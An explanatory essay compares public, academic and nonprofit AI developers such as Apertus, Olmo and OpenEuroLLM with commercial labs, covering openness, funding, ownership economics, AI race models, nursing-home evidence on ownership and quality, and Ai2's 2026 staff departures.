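# Public, academic and mission-driven AI developers compared with commercial labs: incentives and safety practice

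## Who builds AI outside the large commercial labs

A large AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on huge amounts of text, images or sound. The models that most people use come from commercial labs such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which depend on revenue and investors. Universities, state research institutes, charities, volunteer groups and smaller national companies also build large models. They have different funders and overseers, and many of them publish far more of what they make.

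Those differences could improve or weaken safety. A developer without investors has less reason to rush a model out, but it may also lack the staff to find out what the model can do. The evidence is hard to interpret, partly because writers on the subject often conflate three properties that can each occur without the others: who runs a developer and why ("non-commercial"), whom a model is for ("local"), and how much of the model outsiders can download ("open").

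### How developers make a large model

Apertus, a Swiss model made by public universities, is a convenient example because its developers have published nearly every step of making it. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer feeds the model text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). A training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the first Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages on Alps, a Swiss public supercomputer. Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but only continues text, and does not reliably answer questions or decline to.

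Post-training teaches those habits and, at comparatively low cost, shapes much of what users experience as a model's character. The Apertus team first had the model imitate 3.7 million examples, of which only about 16,000 showed a refusal or a similar safety response. The team then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when a program could confirm that its answer was right, as in mathematics. Next, it trained the model on pairs of answers, pushing it towards the better one. The smaller of the two Apertus 1.5 models, with 8 billion parameters, had one more stage, which rewarded agreement with a published charter of values. Its score for agreement with that charter rose from 33% after the imitation stage to 67% at the end.

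The last stage is release. A developer can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their main models, or it can publish the trained parameters, usually called weights. If anyone can download the weights, the model is open-weight, even if the developer withholds everything else. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and documentation.

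The distinction between open weights and open source matters for safety research because an outsider with only the weights can run and alter a model but cannot check what went into it. Meta markets its Llama models as open source, but very little about them is open apart from the weights, according to the European Open Source AI Index, which compares such releases. This is common. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

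A developer can call a release "fully open" before publishing all of it. In September 2026 MBZUAI (2026), a university in Abu Dhabi, announced K2 Horizon, six models of up to 375 billion parameters, as the largest fully open release in history, with weights, code and training data. But *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, the model card for the largest model, said that the data, the training code and the intermediate checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) "will be released".

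### Owners and purposes

Most developers can be classified by who owns them and what they are for. A non-commercial developer is one not run for profit. If a state owns it or provides most of its money, it is also a public developer. A mission-driven developer has founding documents that put a stated purpose above profit. It can be a charity or a company, whether or not it sells anything. A local firm is a company that builds models mainly for one country, region or language.

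The Swiss AI Initiative, which makes Apertus, is a university consortium led by two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre. As Sanders and Schneier (2026) point out in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Swiss civil servants run the project largely apart from the country's political institutions.

OpenEuroLLM applies the same idea across many countries. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a consortium of 20 European institutions that has so far released many smaller reference models, with larger ones to follow. Its listed partners include universities in Prague, Oslo and Helsinki, but also companies such as Germany's Aleph Alpha and France's LightOn.

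Public institutes tend to have narrower goals. AI Singapore, a government initiative, has developed the SEA-LION models since 2023 for Southeast Asian languages and for uses such as public administration and healthcare. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained ALIA, first released in January 2025, to handle Spain's co-official languages.

The best-known nonprofit is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, which makes the Olmo models. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, written by one of the models' developers, says each model comes with its full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints, training logs and a technical report. No government controls Ai2, and it relies on Google and the chipmaker Nvidia for computing power.

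EleutherAI and LAION began as groups of volunteers who met online. EleutherAI assembled the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and trained the Pythia models for researchers to study. LAION compiled image and audio datasets and trained models on public supercomputers in Germany and Italy. Tan and colleagues count 14 million monthly downloads in January 2026 for LAION's audio model CLAP, compared with 6 million for one of Meta's most popular Llama models.

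Te Hiku Media, a non-commercial Māori community broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. According to Mozilla, its licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Te Hiku Media restricts its data on purpose, because publishing everything would defeat that aim.

Local firms also build models. Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, makes models for Indian languages with support from the Indian government, and Naver, which runs South Korea's leading search engine, trains models with a strong emphasis on Korean. Both are ordinary companies with investors. Governments and the press often call such products sovereign models, meaning national alternatives to the dominant foreign ones. Apertus is also called a sovereign model, so the term doesn't indicate what kind of organization owns a model.

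OpenAI and Anthropic are commercial labs, but they also count as mission-driven because each is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose charter names a public purpose alongside profit.

The table lists the three properties for some of these developers. It also includes Alibaba's Qwen models as an example of open weights from a large company.

| Models | Run for profit? | Mainly for one region or language? | What anyone can download |
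|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | No | No | Weights, data, code, documentation |
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | No | No | Weights, data, code, documentation |
| SEA-LION v4 (AI Singapore) | No | Yes | Weights, but not the original training data |
| Speech models (Te Hiku Media) | No | Yes | Not the community recordings |
| Sarvam's models | Yes | Yes | Weights of some models |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Yes | No | Weights of many models |
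| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes | No | Nothing |

AI Singapore trained the earliest versions of SEA-LION from scratch on permissively licensed data. Version 4 consists largely of Google and Alibaba models that AI Singapore trained further, and neither company discloses the data behind them. Sanders and Schneier read the change as a public agency giving up transparency for a more useful model at a price it could afford. The change also means that a public developer now vouches for a model whose pretraining it did not see. AI Singapore has since adapted Apertus too, and one of its staff told Swissinfo that full openness was a reason for the choice (*Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*).

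### Four meanings of "safe"

People who call a model safe may be referring to its training data, its politeness, its resistance to misuse, or its behavior when it acts on its own. Apertus shows that a model can be much safer in some of these respects than in others.

A model can be safe in the sense that its developer gathered the training data lawfully and cleaned it. Website owners can tell automated collectors to stay away, and many have changed their instructions since the standard training collections appeared. The Apertus team checked the original sites' current instructions and removed more than 2.5 million documents. It also removed personal information and trained the model in a way that discourages it from reciting its sources word for word. Sanders and Schneier know of no other developer that honours opt-outs so strictly. These measures protect authors and private individuals,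 but they have little bearing on how the model responds when someone asks for help with a crime.

Researchers usually measure refusal by attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer. Xu and colleagues tested seven models with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 gave harmful answers to only 1.3% of plain requests, but to 31.5% of jailbreaks, prompts that people had written to get around refusals. Its combined rate was 26.5%, compared with 1.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B, a commercial open-weight model of about the same size. So the developer with perhaps the most careful data in the field did far worse on refusal than a company that discloses little about its own data. Commercial models did not always do better, though. In the same test, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had the worst rate of the seven, 39.2%, while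 Ai2's Olmo 3 7B had a rate of 21.0%.

A low attack success rate also provides little evidence about misuse after release. Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, whether the model is Qwen or Apertus. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw the model, but a developer can do none of this once others are running the weights on their own computers. For open-weight models, it is more useful to test how much the model could contribute to serious harm once its refusals are gone. The Apertus team tried to do this by removing the refusals from copies of its release candidates and testing by hand how much help they could give with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, among other things. The team also gave outside evaluators access to these copies.

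The fourth meaning of safety is control of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Control means keeping a capable agent within its instructions, noticing when it leaves them, and being able to stop it. This problem hardly arises for Apertus 1.5, because its developers did not design its post-training for agent use and the released models cannot call tools in their step-by-step reasoning mode. An absence of agent incidents would therefore be weak evidence of the Swiss team's skill. Commercial labs face the problem daily because they sell agents, and public developers such as MBZUAI, which built K2 Horizon with agent tasks in mind, will come to face it too.

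Tan and colleagues, who want more public investment in AI, concede that openly released models are often less safe than closed ones, though they offer no measurements. They reason that many open models are research products, and that adversarial testing, post-training for safety and monitoring need steady funding, which volunteers and underfunded organisations cannot guarantee. This is plausible for refusals and misuse, but it doesn't apply to the lawfulness of training data, where openly documented models have an advantage because outsiders can check them. Tan and colleagues add that developers make important safety decisions during pretraining and data selection, so much is already fixed by the time a model is released. If they are right, developers who start from someone else's weights have given up more influence over safety than they may realise.

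### The capability gap

Fully open models are well behind the leading models. In mid-November 2026, *Vergleich von Modellen mit offenen Gewichten*, a comparison of open-weight models by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, gave the largest K2 Horizon model, which is fully open, 18 points on an index built from nine demanding evaluations. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, less than a tenth of K2 Horizon's 375 billion, scored 20. K2 Horizon's developers nevertheless describe it in the model card as competitive with closed frontier models on agent tasks.

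That list leaves out closed models. On an earlier version of the index, in September, Artificial Analysis had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the lead with 53 points each, while the third-best open-weight model had 42. Different versions use different scales, so the 18 cannot be compared with the 53. Time is a better measure, and Mozilla put the lag between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones at roughly four months in September 2026. The only comparable figure for a fully open model is rougher. A developer at Artificialy, a Swiss firm that works extensively with Apertus, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it launched in 2025. A company can keep its data and code secret and still publish its weights, so that secrecy is evidently not what puts a model at the frontier. But the developers who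 publish everything mostly have less computing power, and they also give up useful data. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that a truly open developer probably cannot use some material, and that performance suffers as a result.

Size explains only part of the difference. Xu and colleagues report that the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 scored 56% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while Alibaba's smaller Qwen3.5 27B scored 82%. The gap also varies by task, and the small Apertus followed precise instructions slightly better than the Qwen model closest to it in size (87% against 84%).

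Any safety comparison has to account for this capability gap, because a weak model can do only limited damage, even if it is bad at refusing harmful requests. The Apertus team describes limited capability as its models' main defence against malicious use, ahead of post-training.

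## What the economics of ownership predicts about safety

Comparing today's models directly confuses the effects of ownership with those of size and money, because developers without investors also tend to have the least computing power. Economists can separate these effects in theory by keeping the technology the same, changing only the owner, and working out what the manager would do.

### Cutting costs under two owners

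Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, built the best-known model of this kind, with prisons as their main case. A government wants a service, and a manager runs it. The manager can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). A prison company might hire cheaper guards, for example. Both sides can see the drop in quality, but neither could prove it in court, so no contract can rule it out. For an AI developer, quality corresponds to safety, and a manager might cut costs by taking a month out of testing before release.

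Ownership matters because the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open. A private owner can cut costs without asking anyone, keeps the saving c(e) and bears none of the damage b(e), and so chooses the effort e that maximises c(e) − e. A public employee needs the government's consent to make the same cut. Because the government cares about the damage, the two bargain over the net gain, c(e) − b(e), and the employee gets only part of it. If the government could realise half the gain with a replacement manager, and the two split the other half evenly, the employee gets a quarter.

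Suppose effort e spent on cutting costs saves c = 4√e but destroys safety worth b = 2√e, half of what it saves. The best effort for society maximises 4√e − 2√e − e, which gives e = 1 and a net gain of 1. The private owner maximises 4√e − e and chooses e = 4. That saves 8 but destroys safety worth 4 and takes effort worth 4, so the net gain is zero. The public employee maximises a quarter of the saving net of the safety loss, 2√e, minus e, and chooses e = 0.0625, for a net gain of 0.44. Public ownership is therefore better in this example, even though the employee leaves most of the worthwhile savings unmade.

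Now let b = 0.5√e, so that cuts do much less damage. The private owner behaves as before, because the owner never took b into account, but the result is now close to ideal and the ranking reverses.

| Damage to safety | Who decides | Effort | Saving | Safety lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 2√e | Best for society | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| b = 2√e | Private owner | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| b = 2√e | Public employee | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
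| b = 0.5√e | Best for society | 3.06 | 7 | 0.88 | 3.06 |
| b = 0.5√e | Private owner | 4 | 8 | 1 | 3.0 |
| b = 0.5√e | Public employee | 0.19 | 1.75 | 0.22 | 1.34 |

With these functions, public ownership becomes the better option once the safety loss exceeds about 43% of the saving. The case for public ownership therefore depends on how much cost-cutting damages the things a contract can't cover.

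The table also shows that the public employee gives up less safety in both cases, and that private ownership wins the second only because its costs are so much lower. But the example leaves out half of the original model, in which managers can also invest in improving quality. A private owner has to negotiate a price for any improvement and gets half its value, while the employee again gets a quarter. If effort i yields safety improvements worth 4√i, the private owner adds 4 and the employee adds 2. After subtracting the losses from cost-cutting, the public developer is safer in the first case (1.5 against 0) and the private one in the second (3 against 1.78). Hart and colleagues prove more generally that costs are always lower under private ownership, while quality can be higher or lower.

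They also assume that an extra cut never does more damage than it saves, though they note that the opposite case is easy to analyse. For AI, people worry most about the opposite case. Skipping a test may save a few million dollars, but a model that helps someone make a biological weapon could do far more damage than that. If the damage is b = 6√e, the best amount of cutting is zero, and the public employee, who could never get consent to cut, does none. The private owner still chooses e = 4, and society loses 8.

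A contract can cover only part of AI safety. Hart and colleagues favour private suppliers for weapons because the buyer can require a weapon to pass well-specified performance tests and because innovation matters so much. They would keep the armed forces public, partly because a government that suspects a general of treason can fire him at once, whereas it would have to wait for a private army to breach its contract. AI shares features with both cases. A buyer can require a low attack success rate on a published test, but nobody can list everything that an agent with access to a company's computers should not do.

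Even detailed contracts leave gaps. The American prison company ESMOR hired former warehouse guards for an immigration detention centre, even though its contract specified what kind of staff to hire. A riot broke out at the centre in 1995. In Tennessee, a private prison that the state rated highly reported 214 injuries over fifteen months, compared with 21 and 51 at two similar state prisons, though the prisons may have recorded injuries differently.

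### Where the model fits AI badly

In the model, the government is the only buyer. Commercial labs sell mostly to businesses and the public, so competition can protect quality in some ways that contracts can't. If customers can judge quality and switch suppliers freely, a private owner who lets quality slip has to accept a lower price, and so has no incentive to cut costs too far. Competition probably protects reliability, which customers notice, but it does much less to stop an AI model from helping a stranger commit fraud, because the paying customer may never find out and loses nothing either way.

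The model also assumes that the government wants what society wants. Hart and colleagues relax this assumption and find that bribery pushes politicians towards too much privatisation, while the wish to reward public-sector workers pushes them towards too little. A more basic problem is that when a public AI developer works largely apart from politicians, as the Apertus team does, there may be no one in government doing the bargaining. The safety benefit of public ownership comes from an overseer who sees the damage and can refuse consent, so there is less reason to expect that benefit without such an overseer.

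Economists also dispute why public managers have weak incentives. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* attributes this to the managers' lack of control rights combined with softer budgets (the government tends to cover their overruns), rather than to their being easy to replace. If that is right, a public developer with a fixed grant and no prospect of a bailout could face much of the same pressure to save money as a company.

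### Trust and shared purpose

This model compares profit-seeking owners with governments, so it doesn't cover charities such as Ai2. The usual economic account of charities comes from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, who argued in 1980 that they exist because of "contract failure", which occurs when buyers can't judge what they are paying for. A daughter who pays for her father's nursing home, for example, may see him for only an hour a week, too little to judge his care. A nonprofit can make a surplus but cannot distribute it to owners, so its managers have less to gain from cheating her, and she may reasonably trust it more.

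Legal scholars have raised two objections to this argument. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* limits it to donors, and treats nonprofits that serve paying customers as solving a different problem. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and that comparing nonprofit and for-profit managers by how much each gains from cheating is a mistake. The second objection seems strong to the extent that managers also weigh what they could lose. A nonprofit manager who gains little by skimping on a safety test may also lose little if the test would have caught a problem.

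The donor version fits non-commercial AI better than the customer version. Anyone can download Olmo or Apertus for free, so there are no buyers who need the reassurance of a nonprofit form. Funders do need reassurance that the developer did the safety work they paid for.

Nonprofits and public bodies may also benefit from staff who believe in the work. Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, model an employer who can't observe effort and so pays a bonus for success. Employees work harder for a larger bonus, and harder still if they value success for its own sake. If success is worth 0.5 to the employer and effort equals the probability of success, an employee who cares only about money gets a bonus of 0.25 and supplies effort of 0.25. One who privately values success at 0.3 gets a bonus of only 0.1 but supplies effort of 0.4.

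This advantage has a limit. In a tight labour market, firms bid for staff until they have no profit left, and the mission-driven employer has to keep up. In the example (leaving fixed wages aside), the values that this employer and its employee each put on success add up to 0.8, so the employer can keep up as long as success is worth no more than that to a commercial firm. Above that value, it can't afford even people who would rather work there. Commercial labs that expect enormous revenue from AI could push pay past this point.

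The model also doesn't specify what the mission is. Staff who joined a public developer to serve a neglected language, or to publish everything, will work hard at that but may not care much about misuse. Besley and Ghatak use the same mechanism to explain why bureaucracies resist change. Reforms that staff dislike reduce their motivation, and managers have to take that loss into account. A team devoted to openness could therefore resist withholding an AI model's weights, even when there was a good safety argument for doing so. The model deliberately ignores legal ownership, and companies with a mission can attract motivated staff just as nonprofits can.

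### Joining the race or staying out

The discussion so far has treated each developer as making its choices alone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI then causes a disaster with a probability of one minus the team's safety level. The teams' "enmity" is how much they mind a rival's success, from 0 (they don't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

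In the version where nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. It also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n with n teams. These two effects balance when safety equals μ/(n × enmity), capped at 1.

With μ and enmity both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams face an 80% chance. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. If two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, their risk rises from 50% to 67%.

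These formulas don't include ownership, so a public or nonprofit developer changes the outcome only by changing the number of teams, their enmity or the gap between them. When capabilities are public knowledge, which is roughly the situation now that outside companies rank every notable model, the leader's safety depends only on enmity and its lead over the runner-up. A developer far behind both has no effect. The makers of fully open models are in this position today, so their restraint does not slow the leaders.

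Public money spent on catching up could raise the risk, because a state-funded developer that reached the frontier would be an extra team. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting in deciding who wins. Governments also fund sovereign models because they don't want to depend on foreign ones, and that preference closely resembles enmity between teams in the model. Joint projects such as OpenEuroLLM are more promising because a consortium counts as one team, and merging teams is among the remedies that Armstrong and colleagues suggest.

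A nonprofit could in principle have very low enmity toward its rivals, if it would be happy for any careful team to win. But people may found a safety-minded developer because they distrust the others, which gives them a strong reason to want to win. A nonprofit charter also doesn't guarantee that a developer will stay independent of investors. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later restructured to raise money from them.

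An obvious weakness of the race model is its assumption that only the winner's AI can do harm. In practice, developers keep releasing models after another developer has taken the lead, and a badly protected open-weight model can cause damage even if it is well behind the frontier.

### Evidence from nursing homes and hospitals

There are too few AI developers to test any of this statistically. But there are thousands of nursing homes and hospitals with different kinds of owners, and researchers have compared them for decades.

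*Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies with results from 1965 to 2003. In 40 of them, all the statistically significant differences favoured nonprofits, while in only three did they all favour for-profits. In the pooled results, nonprofits had 11% more or better-qualified staff, and the odds of a pressure ulcer were 9% lower. Nonprofits also did slightly better on the use of physical restraints and on violations found by inspectors, but those differences could have been due to chance. These effects are modest for any one resident, but the same team estimated that the United States would have 7,000 fewer pressure ulcers if nonprofits ran every home, according to *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care*.

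Hospitals show a smaller gap. Devereaux and colleagues (2002), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of studies comparing mortality rates*, pooled 15 observational studies covering more than 26,000 US hospitals and 38 million patients, and found death rates about 2% higher at for-profit hospitals. More recent results vary. *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents’ mortality* reports that in Australian cities, residents of for-profit care homes had a 13% higher risk of death than residents of nonprofit ones, but it found no significant difference in emergency visits. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that US heart attack patients at for-profit hospitals were less likely to die during their first stay (6.26% against 6.53%) and cost about $4,300 less to treat, but were more likely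 to return within 30 days.

The ownership model predicts that for-profit providers will have lower costs and mixed quality, and the cost prediction holds up well in elderly care. *Where's the evidence?*, a review of economic studies in that field, found six that compared for-profit homes with others, and the for-profits were cheapest in all of them. German homes fit both parts of the prediction. Geraedts, Harrington and colleagues (2015), in *Trade-off Between Quality, Price, and Profit Orientation in Germany's Nursing Homes*, used official audits of all 10,168 homes in the country and found that the for-profits charged about 10% less and scored lower in five of six quality categories.

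The evidence is much less informative about public ownership. Herrera, Rada and colleagues (2014), in *Does Ownership Matter?*, combined nine systematic reviews and found higher death rates in for-profit than in nonprofit facilities, but no clear difference between public providers and either private kind. English care homes are an exception. *Resident funding and care home quality* found that public homes were 2.18 times as likely as for-profit ones to receive a Good or Outstanding rating from inspectors, and homes run by charities or similar bodies were 1.35 times as likely. Results for nonprofits therefore can't simply be applied to public developers.

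All these comparisons have a selection problem, since different owners take on different patients and buildings. For example, patients at US nonprofit dialysis centres had 5% fewer hospital admissions than those at for-profits. *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* reports that this difference disappeared after adjustment for region, how long the centre had had its owner and whether patients had seen a kidney specialist before starting dialysis, though the adjusted comparison left out about a third of the patients for lack of data. Studies of nursing homes that change owners have the same problem. *Skilled Nursing Facility Changes in Ownership and Short-Stay Medicare Patient Outcomes* reports that US homes that changed owners already tended to have lower staffing ratings and more empty beds before the change.

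How researchers count harm also matters. An Illinois study found 3% lower mortality in for-profit homes. But *Facility ownership and mortality among older adults residing in care homes* points out that the study counted only deaths inside the home, and that for-profit homes were more likely to send dying residents to hospital. Similarly, a clean incident record for an open-weight model is weak evidence that the model is safe, because the developer can't see how others use it.

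I would expect only part of the nonprofit advantage to carry over to AI, because it seems to depend on spending.

Nonprofit nursing homes differ most clearly from for-profits in staffing. *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* found a similar gap in US hospitals, where 71% of nurses in for-profits called their staffing levels unsafe, compared with 54% in nonprofits, even though the for-profits had higher margins. Nonprofits seem to do better by spending on staff what a for-profit would keep as profit. A non-commercial AI developer with no surplus can't do that, and a commercial lab that spends a smaller share of its money on safety may still have far more capacity for safety work.

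AI also differs from nursing homes in who is at risk. A neglected nursing home resident is the customer or the customer's relative, and a home with a bad reputation loses business. Someone who loses their savings to a scam written with an AI model never chose the model and has no business to take elsewhere. Market pressure should therefore protect outsiders less than it protects residents, which strengthens the case for an owner who answers to more than customers. But a nonprofit's managers don't automatically answer to outsiders. A government answers to those who are its citizens, but people harmed by an open-weight model may live in a country that had no say in the model's release.

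## Money, computing power and staff

If staffing matters as much in AI as it seems to in nursing homes, the safety of a non-commercial developer's models will depend on how much money the developer has and how its funders let it spend that money.

Ai2, which makes the Olmo models, is the easiest developer to examine because US charities must publish their accounts. According to ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of its tax filings, Ai2 spent $44 million in 2021 and $145 million in 2024. Contributions made up 99% of its revenue in 2024, and it ended that year with net assets equal to slightly less than seven months of spending. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, nearly fifty times Ai2's total spending that year.

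### What the funders ask for

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started Ai2 in 2014 and funded it until his death, when his estate took over. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that his estate finances. The foundation announced that it would give at least $500 million over four years to bioscience, the environment and AI (Fund for Science and Technology, 2025). That averages $125 million a year across all three fields, less than Ai2 alone spent in 2024, though the foundation expects its annual giving to grow.

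Ai2 used to receive an overall sum each year from the foundation that funds it. In March 2026, people familiar with the arrangement told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that the foundation was switching to funding proposals for particular projects (*Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*). They expected it to favour practical uses of AI over building general-purpose open models. A spokesperson for the foundation replied that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same" and that it was still developing its strategy. The change matters for safety because a developer funded by project grants may have to ask its funder before moving money to a newly discovered problem, which a developer with a general budget can do on its own.

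Research grants come with more explicit conditions. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) agreed to support an Ai2 project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI) with $75 million, and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to add $77 million. In return, Ai2 and four partner universities must build fully open models for scientists in fields such as biology, energy and materials. GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI lands $152M from Nvidia and NSF* says that most of the money will go on computing power, and that Ai2 expected the first major model about 18 months into the project, which would be early 2027.

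The NSF is committing its share in stages. Its award for *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science* runs from August 2025 to July 2030, and the award record lists $18.1 million committed so far out of an estimated $75 million. The grant programme's rules, set out in the NSF's *Mid-scale Research Infrastructure-2 (Mid-scale RI-2)* (2023), require projects to train students and allow companies to take part only as partners or subcontractors. The grants do not cover research, operations or maintenance after the infrastructure is in place, and applicants must explain who will pay for them.

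That exclusion makes sense for a telescope, whose host university can take over the running costs. OMAI's infrastructure is a set of models. The project description in HigherGov's *Open multimodal AI infrastructure to accelerate science* says the project will keep them up to date with new scientific publications and eventually offer them as a free or very cheap service. Someone else will have to pay for that service, including any monitoring for misuse.

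Other public developers receive computing time as well as money. ETH Zurich said in July 2025 that the Swiss AI Initiative, which makes Apertus, had more than 20 million GPU hours a year on the Alps supercomputer, along with financial support from the board of the federal institutes of technology for 2025 to 2028. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one AI chip, so 20 million would keep about 2,300 of Alps's more than 10,000 chips busy all year. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that time would cost $40 million a year, which is generous by academic standards.

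OpenEuroLLM, the European consortium, began in February 2025 with a three-year budget of €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the European Union. The budget excludes supercomputer time. Divided equally among 20 institutions, it would give each about €1.9 million. The consortium has to produce open models that cover the EU's official languages and comply with EU rules. Its goals also include more safety evaluation results in those languages, so at least some of the money should go to testing.

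Companies also fund non-commercial developers, usually for a specific purpose. Bishop (2026) reports in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* that Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, which pay for time on rented computers. Ai2 will use the money to turn NeuralGCM, a Google weather model, into an open tool for projecting the climate 5 to 50 years ahead.

| Recipient | Main source | Support | Period | What the funder gets |
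|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | Allen's foundation | Part of at least $500 million | Four years from 2025 | Increasingly, specific projects |
| Ai2 (OMAI) | NSF | $75 million | August 2025 to July 2030 | Fully open science models, student training |
| Ai2 (OMAI) | Nvidia | $77 million | Five years | Models built on its own hardware |
| Ai2 (climate) | Google | About $5 million, $1.8 million in credits | Announced November 2026 | An open version of its weather model for climate |
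| Swiss AI Initiative | Swiss public institutions | Over 20 million GPU hours a year, plus money | 2025 to 2028 | Open models and research |
| OpenEuroLLM | EU and partners | €37.4 million, plus computing time | Three years from February 2025 | Open models for European languages |

Commercial labs get their money from investors, who expect growth, and from customers, who expect the product to keep working. Both can push a lab to release models quickly. But customers' monthly payments also give a lab a reason to keep fixing a model after release and a steady income to do it with. None of the funding in the table comes from repeat payments by customers.

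### Ai2 in 2026

On 12 March 2026 Ai2 told its staff of about 200 that Ali Farhadi, chief executive since July 2023, was leaving. Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer, was also leaving. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research on the largest models, where companies were spending billions of dollars a year on computing power. Asked why Farhadi couldn't do that at Ai2, Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of donated money.

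Hilf is clearly right about the cost. At OpenAI's 2024 rate of spending on computing, the Allen foundation's entire $3.1 billion would last less than six months. It is less clear that being a nonprofit is the obstacle. MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, trained a model with 375 billion parameters, so a non-commercial developer can apparently build very large models if its backer is rich enough. Ai2's backers are rich for philanthropists, but they have less money than an oil-rich state.

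Later that month Microsoft hired Farhadi and Lebrecht, along with senior researchers Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo, and Ranjay Krishna, who led Ai2's Molmo models for images and text. By May, GeekWire had counted at least ten former Ai2 people at Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team. They joined the company's Superintelligence team and work on its advanced models, including post-training. Microsoft wants its own advanced models so that it depends less on OpenAI.

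The ten people who left had made Ai2's best-known models, and Hajishirzi was also one of the lead researchers on OMAI. They were only about 5% of Ai2's staff, and Ai2 called them "a small number of departures". But they are hard to replace as a group because they had trained several generations of large models together and knew why earlier attempts failed.

Some of this fits the economists' account of mission-driven employers, who can pay less until rivals bid too high. But Ai2 did not pay badly. Farhadi earned about $2.1 million in 2024 and Hajishirzi about $633,000 in 2023, according to tax filings. Hilf's explanation was computing power, which is not part of the economic model. A researcher whose mission is to train very large models may be better able to pursue it at a company than at a charity, even for the same salary.

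The change in the Allen foundation's approach probably contributed too. GeekWire's unnamed sources linked it to the departures, and it would have given people who build general-purpose models an obvious reason to leave. Hilf said that Ai2 had full funding for every programme planned for 2026. Support for the departing researchers' kind of work was less certain after that year.

Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, took over as interim chief executive. In an interview with Ai2 (2026) on 1 May, he named four priorities: understanding how models behave and making them more reliable, AI tools for scientists, robotics, and environmental work. A week later, Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) announced that the first OMAI computing cluster was running. GeekWire reports that the cluster is outside Austin, Texas. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, had also returned to Ai2 to lead Olmo research.

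Ai2 has kept publishing. *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, from 1 December, presents a fully open research agent with 4 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of MBZUAI's largest model. Recent job notices suggest that Ai2 is also adjusting to its new funding. *Young Investigator, Open Language Models for Biology* offers $159,650 to a postdoctoral researcher who will adapt an open language model such as Olmo to data from the brain cells of people with Alzheimer's disease. The duties in *Lead Partnerships Manager, Development and Innovation* include judging whether a partnership would bring in money for work Ai2 already wants to do.

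### Influence without the best model

Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training for Olmo, also left Ai2 in 2026. In *Farewell Ai2*, published in Interconnects, he asks why the models were influential despite being obviously far behind the frontier, even among models of similar size.

Lambert's main answer is that Ai2's best work serves as research infrastructure. When a developer publishes the whole recipe for a model, other researchers can change one part and see what happens. They can investigate far more questions than Ai2 could on its own. A slightly better model with a secret recipe would be of little use to them. Lambert describes visiting a leading university where many graduate students were building on Olmo.

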